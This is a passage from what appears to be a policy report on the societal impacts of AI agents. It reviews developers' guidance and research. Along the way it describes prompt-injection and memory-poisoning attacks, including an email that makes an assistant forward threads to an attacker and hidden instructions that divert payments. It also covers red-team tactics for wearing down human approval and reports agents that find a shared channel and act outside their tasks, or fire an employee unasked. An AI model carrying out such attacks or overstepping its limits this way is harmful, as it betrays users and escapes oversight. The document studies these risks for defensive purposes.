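Two models may fail on the same question because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the questions that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The objection carries some weight because Manish Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem and Nikhil Garg co-wrote the 2025 study.

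But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed hardly correlated, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity.

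Kohli's study partly avoids this problem because he measured each item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on his main set of questions, depending on how finely he divided the items. However, the questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

When the loan company's chatbots fail together, the immediate effect is much the same whether they share a flaw or face an unusually hard set of applications. The cause matters more when the company chooses a remedy, because a model from another developer could help with a shared flaw but probably not with applications that are hard for every model.

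People often make the same mistakes as each other, so it is fair to compare agents with the people they would replace. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If that holds for other work, replacing a varied group of people with several models would make mistakes more alike, even if each model were as accurate as the people.

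### Markets and groups of agents

The studies of shared mistakes had models answer questions separately. Deployed agents also react to the same news and to one another, which can make a shared error larger or smaller. Most of the evidence on this comes from theorems and simulations.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market with AI traders and others that bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high, with an instruction to use a lower one. In a market with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

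This was a severe test, because real traders see conflicting information and the random traders ignored the news, so it couldn't mislead them. But the simulation shows how agreement that helps in normal times can do harm when the shared information is wrong. In a separate experiment with seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, even after allowing for their common response to mispricing. Having the same provider made no significant difference to how alike they traded.

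Markets can also limit the damage. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI shippers at first crowded toward the same carriers. Limited capacity and changing prices then partly reversed this, at the shippers' expense, but concentration still settled at 2.4 times the level that random choices would have produced.

When agents pass errors to one another, the number that fail depends on how many further failures each one causes. If the average is 0.5, one initial failure leads to about two in total. At 0.9 it leads to about ten, and above one the failures can spread through much of the system. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that contagion among agents has a threshold of this kind, and that dividing the agents into separate groups can help contain it.

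Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, also prove that adding more agents built on the same foundation model cannot remove the risk that comes from the model. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk either, and that the only way to do so is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. That conclusion rests partly on their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. Their numbers are illustrative, so their results don't measure how large the risk is at real banks.

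Agents can also influence one another without a technical fault. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play a game in which random pairs tried to choose the same word, and each group settled on one. The researchers then added agents that always used a different word. Using a mathematical model, they estimated that in one group running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could switch everyone from one particular word to another, but switching the group back would take more than 63%.

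An attacker might therefore need to control only a few agents to change what the rest do. Moving the group to a third word first sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed, but in fewer than 10% of cases. The choice of word had no practical consequences, and agents doing real work may be harder to sway.

Flint and colleagues also cite an observation from outside these games, in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel and within days converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. If such agents belonged to different companies, no company could fix the problem alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes this point about agents that interact across organizations.

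### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical problems in just over a week. The Microsoft outage on November 11 interrupted the AI assistant Copilot along with Outlook and Teams, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. An agent that worked through Outlook would also have lost access to its email, whichever model it ran on.

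The cluster of outages as a whole is much weaker evidence of correlated failure. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The outages seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

Clusters like this can happen by chance. Suppose 100 large organizations each have one newsworthy outage a year, at random times. The average week would have about two, but about two weeks a year would have five or more. People would notice those weeks and look for a common cause.

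Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that AI could still have contributed indirectly, through hurried patches for the flaws that AI tools are finding. Outages at several organizations could then have the same cause even if no fault spread between them. Investigators could test this by checking whether the failed updates were meant to fix flaws that AI had found.

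## Did later agent guidance return to these impacts?

Companies that develop AI models have published a good deal of advice on agents since 2023, but they seldom returned to the four indirect impacts in eight documents from 2025 and 2026. IBM named labor displacement, and Microsoft described problems that resemble parts of adoption races and correlated failures. None of the eight documents includes a recommended practice for addressing any of the four impacts across society.

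The documents come from five companies. OpenAI published *A practical guide to building agents* in 2025. Anthropic published a framework of five principles the same year, and its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) describes how the company applies them. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains how Google protects agents from attacks and mistakes. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists 27 ways agents can fail, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) adds seven more. IBM's AI Ethics Board published *AI agents* (2025), a paper on opportunities, risks and mitigations, and IBM's online atlas of AI risks has an entry on jobs, *AI agents' impact on jobs risk for AI*.

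### Scoring the documents

The table below scores each document from 0 to 3 on each impact. A document gets 0 if it does not mention the impact, 1 if it names the impact or describes a harm that is part of it, 2 if it explains how the impact comes about, and 3 if it also recommends a practice and says who should carry it out.

The 2023 paper gets 2 in every column because Shavit and colleagues explain how each impact could arise but mostly don't say who should do what. Their advice to policymakers on correlated failures comes closest to a 3, but it is an aim rather than a practice.

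| Document | Adoption races | Labor displacement | Offense-defense balance | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI, practical guide, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, framework, August 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, principles in practice, April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Díaz and colleagues (Google), May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bryan and colleagues (Microsoft), April 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
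| Microsoft, update, June 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IBM, paper, March 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IBM, atlas entry on jobs, May 2025 | – | 2 | – | – |

The dashes appear because the atlas entry covers only jobs. For Bryan and colleagues, a 0 means that none of the 27 failure modes is the impact in question. Each 0 applies only to the document in that row, since the same company may have covered the impact in another publication.

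Several of the scores of 1 depend on a generous reading. If a score required naming the impact outright, only IBM's two scores for labor displacement would remain. Advice on protecting an agent from attackers doesn't count toward the offense-defense column, because a company can protect its own agent without knowing whether agents in general help attackers more than defenders.

### Better answers on direct harm

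The later documents answer some of the questions that Shavit and colleagues left open, such as how to keep hurried users from approving everything an agent proposes. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, so its coding agent now has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts work.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent a year testing deployed agents. The weakness it could exploit most consistently was in human approval, which it got around by wearing users down with requests or by splitting an attack into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft now advises deployers to break a compound action into its parts before asking for approval, and to describe those parts using the agent's actual tool calls, not the agent's own description. It also advises stricter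 approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

Shavit and colleagues also worried that an agent might ask its user too many questions. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing when it would otherwise have to guess. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks.

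The biggest addition is advice on hijacking, which the seven practices of 2023 did not cover. All five companies now offer it. In a case study, Bryan and colleagues planted an instruction in an ordinary-looking email to an AI assistant, which stored the instruction in its memory. When a relevant message arrived later, the assistant replied to the sender and then forwarded the thread to the attacker. It handled unrelated emails normally, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares such attacks to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking the rules. The more elaborate attacks are hard to filter out because recognizing them can be as hard as recognizing a lie.

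Díaz and colleagues combine fixed rules with AI models that judge each situation. A program outside the agent's model might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Such rules are predictable, but a rule about email cannot easily distinguish a summary the user wanted from a leak of confidential data. Models trained to recognize attacks handle context better, but a new kind of attack may fool them.

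Practices like these can reduce indirect impacts too, but they were designed for one agent at a time. If an attacker found a prompt that made 10,000 agents, all with Google's example rules, each buy a $99 gift card, the total loss would be $990,000, yet no purchase would be large enough to need confirmation. A firm with 20 of the agents would see only $1,980 in odd purchases and might attribute them to a few mistakes. Somebody would have to compare the records of many firms to recognize the attack.

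### Several agents in one product

Much of the guidance discusses "multi-agent" systems, but the term usually refers to agents that one company has put together for one job, so these discussions are usually not a return to correlated failures. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a manager agent sends a phrase to separate translation agents for Spanish, French and Italian. In another, a triage agent passes a customer's question about an order to the agent for orders. Anthropic writes about subagents, which are further copies of Claude working on parts of the same task, and about how the user can keep track of them.

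Problems within such a group can be serious. In one of Bryan and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way. If the system originally had nine agents and decided by simple majority, the attacker would win every vote. This resembles the word-choosing experiments in which a few committed agents changed what a whole group did. But here one company runs the entire system, so it can remove the extra agents, find out who had access to the code and retake the votes.

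A useful test is whether the company running the product could solve the problem alone. If a triage agent keeps sending repair requests to the sales agent, the company can rewrite the triage agent's instructions. If the agents of 50 retailers all refuse the same customer a refund because they run on the same model, one retailer can correct its own agent, but the other 49 agents will still refuse.

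Some of Microsoft's advice could also be useful between companies. Bryan and colleagues include agents from separate systems that work toward a shared objective. For high-risk uses, Microsoft recommends that every message between agents carry an identity the recipient can verify, so that a hijacked agent cannot gain extra permissions by claiming to be a supervisor. One company can set this up for its own agents, but agents from different companies would need a common system for issuing and checking identities, which Shavit and colleagues had already left as an open question.

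### IBM on jobs

Later guidance generally doesn't discuss these impacts, and IBM's is the clearest exception. After its tables of risks and challenges, IBM's Ethics Board lists four societal impacts: effects on human dignity, human agency, jobs and the environment. It devotes a single sentence to jobs, warning that wide adoption of agents could automate many roles and displace workers.

IBM reasons in the atlas entry that as businesses come to trust agents, they may be more motivated to use them in place of people. Displaced workers could lose income, and retraining may be difficult because the technology changes quickly.

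Shavit and colleagues based their argument on what agents can do, whereas IBM's depends on how far businesses trust agents. If IBM is right, advice that makes agents more reliable could speed up displacement, since a business is more likely to replace a clerk with an agent that rarely makes mistakes. None of the companies discusses this tension in these documents, although nearly all of their advice is meant to make agents more trustworthy.

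IBM offers nothing specific for workers who lose their jobs. Its closest suggestion is "adversarial collaboration", in which an AI system questions the basis for a person's decision instead of recommending a different one. IBM presents this as a way to protect people's dignity when automation reduces their role. It might help a loan officer who still makes the decisions, but not one who has lost their job.

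IBM's section on benefits gives the example of the company's AskHR assistant, which handles 94% of employees' queries and resolves about 10.1 million interactions a year. IBM credits the assistant with freeing its human resources team for work such as strategic planning. The paper doesn't give the team's size before and after the assistant was introduced, which would have been more informative about displacement than the general warning.

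OpenAI's guide advises teams to look for work that has resisted automation because it involves judgment, unwieldy rules or unstructured text. Its examples include approving refunds, reviewing vendors' security and processing home insurance claims. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues saw a risk to workers in automating this kind of work, but the guide presents it only as an opportunity.

In one of Bryan and colleagues' scenarios, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee without asking. This is a direct harm rather than labor displacement, because the agent did something the company had not wanted.

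Anthropic's two documents are harder to score on this impact. Its framework closes with the potential benefits of agents for work, education, healthcare and scientific discovery. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that agents "will reshape how people work". This could refer to lost jobs, but it could equally mean that people will keep their jobs and do them differently, so it scores 0 in the table.

### Shared suppliers and lost skills

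Microsoft came closest to addressing correlated failure when it described a failure mode called organizational knowledge loss. Bryan and colleagues imagine an organization that hands its financial recordkeeping to agents. The agents' provider then goes out of business, and nobody at the organization knows how to produce the accounts by hand or rebuild the process in another system. They also warn that such an organization would cope less well with technology outages, and that worry about losing access could tie it to one vendor.

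Shavit and colleagues had a similar concern about fading expertise, but Bryan and colleagues apply it to one organization. If the failed provider had 500 customers, they would all need accountants in the same month, and there might not be enough.

IBM describes another part of the problem, in which an agent that modifies a database can introduce a bias that affects others who use the same data. Agents could pass errors to one another this way, but IBM classes the problem as a fairness risk and does not discuss how far an error might spread.

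Microsoft's 2026 update has the most concrete evidence. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, came out in January 2026, and an audit soon afterward found 512 vulnerabilities. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys. OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons contained 336 malicious plugins, some disguised as trading bots. An agent can also pick up harmful instructions from a tool's plain-language description, without anyone tampering with program code.

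Microsoft recommends that operators list every outside component their agents use, verify its origin and lock its version to prevent unnoticed changes. These are concrete practices, and operators are responsible for them, so a reader who considers shared components central to correlated failure could give the update a 3. It scores 1 in the table because Microsoft presents the practices as a way for each operator to protect its own agents. An operator can carefully check a plugin that everybody else also depends on. If thousands of operators lock the same version and a flaw is then found in it, all of them remain vulnerable until they update.

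OpenAI's advice on human intervention has a similar limit. In its guide, OpenAI advises deployers to pass a task to a person when an agent fails repeatedly or is about to do something risky. It considers human oversight most important early on, and recommends it for risky actions until confidence in the agent grows. This works well for isolated errors, but it would do little for the loan company whose chatbots all fail on one day, especially if the company had cut its staff as its confidence grew. OpenAI also suggests using different models for different tasks, but to save time and money rather than to avoid a shared weakness.

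### Races, attackers and defenders

Adoption races receive even less attention. Microsoft writes that open-source agent frameworks went mainstream "faster than the security community was ready for", but it does not mention the other element of an adoption race, the fear of falling behind a competitor. Many early users may simply have been excited by a free new tool.

Several documents advise the kind of caution that a race would discourage. OpenAI tells teams to start small, test with real users and use conventional software where it would do the job. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its general advice to developers, recommends that people review a model's output before anyone uses it, especially when the output is code. This advice would probably not have swayed the software company in the 2023 example, which skipped this check to keep up with a rival.

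None of the later documents addresses the offense-defense balance, though two give related examples. Anthropic mentions Trellix, a cybersecurity firm that uses Claude to sort and investigate security problems. Bryan and colleagues illustrate a multi-agent system with a group of agents that monitor security tools and prioritize incidents for human analysts. Both examples only illustrate what agents do. Neither includes evidence of how well such systems perform, which would have been valuable.

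Díaz and colleagues write that AI-based defenses make attacks considerably more difficult and expensive. They are referring to attacks on an agent that has those defenses, not to the overall offense-defense balance. An agent could be almost impossible to hijack and still be very good at helping its owner break into other people's networks.

### Measures that need several companies

Anthropic's 2026 document has a section on what companies cannot do alone, which is some evidence that the 2023 paper's systemic concerns had not disappeared. Anthropic asks for three forms of cooperation, though the stated purpose is to make agents secure and reliable.

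The first is shared benchmarks, which it suggests standards bodies such as NIST could maintain with industry groups. Companies currently use their own methods to test how well their agents resist hijacking, and nobody independently verifies the results. Good benchmarks might also weaken an adoption race by letting customers compare how safe different agents are. They would help only with the qualities they measured, and sellers might neglect the rest.

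Anthropic also wants more developers to publish evidence of how people use agents and where agents perform poorly, to give policymakers more complete information. This evidence could support the ecosystem monitoring that Shavit and colleagues proposed, but it usually comes out too late to stop a failure that spreads within hours.

The third request is for open standards. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic argues that an open protocol lets engineers build security in once instead of patching each deployment separately. Microsoft counts 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 for software related to the protocol. Many of these may be faults in particular products rather than in the standard, but if nearly everyone uses one protocol, a flaw in its design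 exposes them all. Neither company discusses this trade-off in these documents.

In 2020, Microsoft worked with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and 11 other organizations to catalog attacks on machine learning systems, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). A similar group could plausibly catalog failures that affect many companies' agents at once.

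Systemic questions are more prominent outside the companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026) has a chapter on societal resilience, with sections on monitoring the AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and the infrastructure and institutions that agents need. A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles. Two of them, interruptibility and legibility, have the same names as practices in the 2023 paper. Another, "multi-agent stability", has no counterpart among that paper's seven practices.

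## Did developers take up these impacts in other publications?

Developers have written about most of the four impacts outside their agent guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals for how governments could respond to job losses, and both give vetted security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft have studied what might happen when many agents interact. Developers have followed up least on adoption races. A company looking for advice on its own agents would probably miss all of this work, because little of it is written for deployers.

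### OpenAI's industrial policy

In April 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page paper of policy ideas to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The company described the ideas as "early and exploratory" in the accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists 11 proposals for the economy and nine for making society more resilient.

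Several of the economic proposals are far more detailed than the "policy measures" that Shavit and colleagues had suggested in 2023. A public wealth fund would invest on behalf of all citizens, so that they share in growth from AI. Cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. OpenAI also wants to shift taxes toward capital. If a country taxes $100 million of wages at 30%, it collects $30 million. If AI then turns $40 million of those wages into profits taxed at 15%, it collects only $24 million, although total income is the same.

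Most of these proposals need a government to act. Two depend more on employers, who would give workers a formal say in how AI is used and pass on productivity gains as higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The list doesn't specify whether the law should require employers to do this, and it doesn't mention agents.

Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that a key question for many skeptical readers was how far to trust OpenAI's motives, and that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Those motives matter when deciding who should pay for a wealth fund, because OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer, but they have no bearing on whether the fund would work.

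OpenAI also paid others to examine the ideas. Its call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required applicants to name a specific proposal that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". More than 400 people and organizations responded. In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 grants totaling $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The 2023 program for research on agents had offered similar sums, but this time OpenAI named the recipients.

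Indirect impacts are hard to compensate when workers must prove that a particular firm's agent took their job. In one of the projects, the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, will design a "livelihood insurance" that avoids this problem by paying out when an occupation as a whole changes. But the payroll data suggest that AI mostly affects people who were never hired, and insurance tied to an occupation might not cover people who have yet to enter it.

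Only one of the 14 project descriptions mentions agents. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use them to simulate how households would respond to government payments, so the project doesn't study the agents themselves. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework* in June, with proposals for the United States that depend on how bad unemployment gets.

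| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, top-up pay for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, and tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer automatically, payments to people who have exhausted it, and rules on how fast firms displace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes and a universal basic income among the options to study |

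Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so only the first row applies so far. The unemployment rate is a familiar trigger and governments measure it regularly, but it can fall even when employers are cutting jobs, as it did that month. Anthropic also wants governments to watch workforce participation, underemployment and wages.

Anthropic also advises companies that adopt AI to build training into the rollout, decide in advance how to use the time that AI frees up, retrain and redeploy people as their roles change, and redesign junior jobs around AI. This advice would have scored 3 for labor displacement in an agent guidance document, and none of the later documents scored more than 2.

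The framework also contains the clearest description in these publications of a race between firms. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of job displacement. It insists that these apply to every firm, because any firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. The game about vetting involved the same problem, but Anthropic's concern here is how quickly firms replace workers rather than whether they vet their agents.

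The same logic is a problem for Anthropic's voluntary advice. A firm that keeps and retrains its staff while its rivals cut theirs could also lose business, well before unemployment reaches 10%. The proposed tax credits would cover part of the cost, but Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud.

### Measuring how people use agents

Anthropic's data on how people use Claude have gradually become data about agents. When the company launched its Economic Index in February 2025, it classified 57% of use as AI working with a person and 43% as AI doing the task, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Most use at that time was conversation. By Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), sessions increasingly consisted of long agent tasks, so the company had to change its methods.

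The June report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than those in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

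Anthropic also linked these records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs, but the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may be because delegating makes people more productive, or because confident people delegate more. The survey overrepresents people in computing jobs, who made up about 30% of respondents compared with 4% of US employment.

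In a separate study of its agent Claude Code, covering about 235,000 people, Anthropic asks whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. If they can, agents might open programming tasks to more people and make programmers' skills less rare, which is one of the ways Shavit and colleagues thought workers could lose job security.

Claude usage data do not show when a company decides against hiring someone, such as a clerk. Anthropic concedes that one company's data are incomplete. It calls for requirements that AI companies, including itself, and other firms report how they deploy AI and how this affects their workers.

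### When a balance becomes a threshold

Developers have followed up on the offense-defense balance mainly through their frontier safety frameworks and programs for defenders. These frameworks typically set levels of dangerous capability and the precautions a model needs at each level. One example is the "Critical" level for hacking that led OpenAI to delay its Astra model.

A threshold has advantages over the 2023 advice, which told unspecified "actors" to watch for shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders. The company can test its own model, and it knows who has to decide whether to release it. But a model's score doesn't measure that balance. Suppose a model can find 100 exploitable flaws in the software that hospitals use. If the software's makers get the model first and fix 95 of them, attackers are left with five, but if they fix only 20, attackers are left with 80. The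 model's capability, and therefore its rating, would be the same in both cases.

Thresholds can also miss harm from weaker models. Many of the AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 exploited no new weaknesses, so cheap models well short of a "Critical" rating may have been enough to carry them out. A company's framework also doesn't cover the models attackers can get from other developers.

Programs that give defenders better access address the balance between attackers and defenders more directly, because they try to change which side benefits first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is one example. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, expanded in 2026, gives qualifying security professionals advanced cyber capabilities and blocks fewer of their requests. A clinic that employs no such professionals would benefit mainly if its software suppliers took part.

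In its industrial policy, OpenAI proposes developing tools and markets for detecting and preventing misuse of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. This resembles the differential technological development that Shavit and colleagues recommended. None of the 14 grants went to a project on cyberdefense, although one supports the international sharing of information about biological risks.

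### Google DeepMind on interacting agents

Researchers have given correlated failures more attention than policy teams have, and the research deals directly with agents. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions for a user. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk, helped write the chapter on cooperation.

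That chapter is about assistants that each serve their own user well but together produce a bad result. For example, Rita wants Japanese food, Robert wants Italian, and each has an assistant trying to book a table for the two of them. If Rita's assistant books a sushi restaurant a split second before Robert's can respond, and then refuses to change the booking, Rita gets her way. Gabriel and colleagues expect the most successful assistants to be those that commit fastest and most firmly. This race is between assistants already in use, so it differs from a race to adopt them. It could matter a great deal if the assistants worked for public officials dividing up a budget.

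Gabriel and colleagues suggest building limits into assistants for problems that a law can settle. A regulator would impose the limits, or developers would agree on them, and penalties would keep any provider from gaining by breaking them for its users. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such rules in advance for many other problems, such as how much each country should cut its pollution.

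The chapter also discusses runaway processes, using the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, as its example. US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Many experts blame trading algorithms, whose sales pushed prices down and set off more sales. The cycle ended only when a circuit breaker paused trading. Gabriel and colleagues want researchers to look for similar feedback loops among assistants and to build circuit breakers to stop them. They also suggest continuously monitoring assistants' effects on society, including on people who do not use them, and say regulators may need the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant. Shavit and colleagues had proposed both circuit breakers and monitoring a few months earlier.

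In their chapter on the economy, Gabriel and colleagues expected demand for programmers to stay strong even if AI came to write 80% or 90% of new code, a condition they called "another big if". Anthropic has since reported figures in that range for its own code. The forecast was about programmers as a whole, so it could still be correct even if companies hired far fewer beginners.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine markets in which agents trade with one another. They use "permeability" to mean how much events in these markets affect the human economy. Giving agents their own currency, with limits on converting it into dollars, could reduce permeability, so that a crash in their markets would do less damage elsewhere. No single company can set permeability, because it depends on how everyone uses agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable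 agent economy to develop by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

They also worry that people with better agents will get better deals and use the money to buy still better agents. One remedy they consider is to give every user's agent the same budget of virtual currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power, though they admit that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly.

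Their five recommendations are to

1. write liability law that can treat a group of coordinated agents as one accountable entity,
2. develop open standards so that agents from different providers can work together,
3. build automated monitors that freeze a malfunctioning agent at once and pass the hardest cases to people,
4. test small agent economies in supervised pilots, and
5. invest in training and a stronger safety net for workers.

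The third would address a spreading failure more directly than anything in the agent guidance documents. But Tomašev and colleagues do not say who would run the monitors or have the authority to freeze another company's agent. Only the proposal for pilots clearly names participants: private firms, academic researchers and regulators. The paper also cites Shavit and colleagues' 2023 paper for the suggestion that the law might forbid transactions with unregistered agents, so it draws on that paper for attributability, as Meridian Prime's call for research does.

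### Microsoft's simulated market

Neither Google DeepMind paper reports experiments of its own on these risks. Microsoft researchers ran such experiments in a simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked questions, and chose among offers from the businesses' agents. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

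Each customer wanted certain items and features. An order that included all of them was worth twice its average price to the customer, and an order that lacked any of them was worth nothing. For example, if a dinner cost $20 on average and an agent bought it for $18 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gained $22 ($40 − $18). If the restaurant lacked parking the customer needed, the customer lost $18.

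When the researchers gave agents the three best matches to choose from, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The most striking result was that agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Every model tested had this bias, including models from different developers, so a customer who switched from one to another would still have had the problem. This is a correlated failure in Shavit and colleagues' sense, though Bansal and colleagues do not use the term.

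Bansal and colleagues warn that this could start an "arms race for response speed", because a restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices. It could also discourage businesses from checking their agents' messages, because a contractor who has an employee check each quote before the agent sends it will answer later than a competitor who doesn't, and may lose the job. The experiments did not test whether businesses would drop such checks, since neither the agents nor the market could learn from earlier results.

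Other results varied more between models. Some businesses in the simulation posted fake awards or false warnings about food poisoning at their competitors, and some hid instructions for customers' agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while hidden instructions often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. The market's data were invented and the models date from 2025, so newer agents may well do better. Bansal and colleagues recommend testing whole markets before deployment, because tests of a single agent can miss problems that appear at scale. They published their software so that others can run such tests. They also suggest keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases.

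### What a company deploying agents would see

There is a good case for dividing the work this way. A firm that builds an agent to file receipts cannot create a public wealth fund or reform unemployment insurance, and covering these subjects would make a guide longer and less useful. Governments need the economic data more than most deployers do. The division works less well for advice that a single company could follow, because some of that advice appears only in publications written for other readers.

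| Publication | Are agents the subject? | What a company deploying agents could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 policy ideas | No | Give workers a say in how it uses AI, and share the gains with them |
| Anthropic, policy framework | No | Plan how to use freed-up time, and redesign junior jobs |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | Increasingly | Compare its own use of agents with other people's |
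| Gabriel and colleagues | Yes | Support shared limits on what assistants may do for their users |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Yes | Take part in supervised pilots |
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | Test its agent in a simulated market before using it in a real one |

OpenAI's practical guide helps teams choose work for an agent, such as approving refunds, but contains nothing about the people who now do that work. Anthropic published advice about such workers two months after its latest agent principles, so the principles could not have referred to it when they came out. Some business customers may get the advice through training that Anthropic says it offers. Anthropic could also update the principles' web page to link to the advice. The page with its 2025 agent framework already links to its Cyber Verification Program, though only under related content.

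Developers have followed up most on labor displacement, with data, detailed proposals and some money for outside research. They have also made decisions about which models to release, and to whom, because of the offense-defense balance. There is good research on correlated failures, but no developer in these publications commits to acting on it or measures how many organizations depend on the same model. OpenAI's proposal for companies to report AI failures and near misses to the authorities could help if it covered failures by ordinary deployed agents.

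No publication is devoted to adoption races. They come up in Anthropic's remark about firms that slow down alone and, less directly, in Microsoft's results on response speed. Nobody in this work asks whether companies vet their agents less because they fear their competitors. AI providers are unusually well placed to find out, because they can see how their customers use their tools. Anthropic already measures how much people delegate to Claude, and could study whether firms in an industry delegate more and check less after a competitor announces that it is using agents.

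## Why were practices missing, and why did the subject fade from agent guidance?

Shavit and colleagues offered seven practices for direct harms and none for indirect impacts, and later agent guidance hardly mentioned indirect impacts. The two gaps probably have different causes. In 2023, the paper's method suited harms that someone could have prevented, and too little was known about agents in wide use to write detailed advice. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the later gap, because evidence had been accumulating. Most of the later documents were for people who build or buy agents, who have little reason to ask about effects on others.

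### No single party at fault

In April 2024, Shavit, the white paper's lead author, explained its method to OpenAI's online community in a talk, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (Shavit, 2024). He said that he and his colleagues had imagined an agent going wrong and asked what someone could reasonably have done to prevent it. He described an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travelers. When the passenger sued, the airline claimed that the chatbot was responsible, but the judge rejected that argument.

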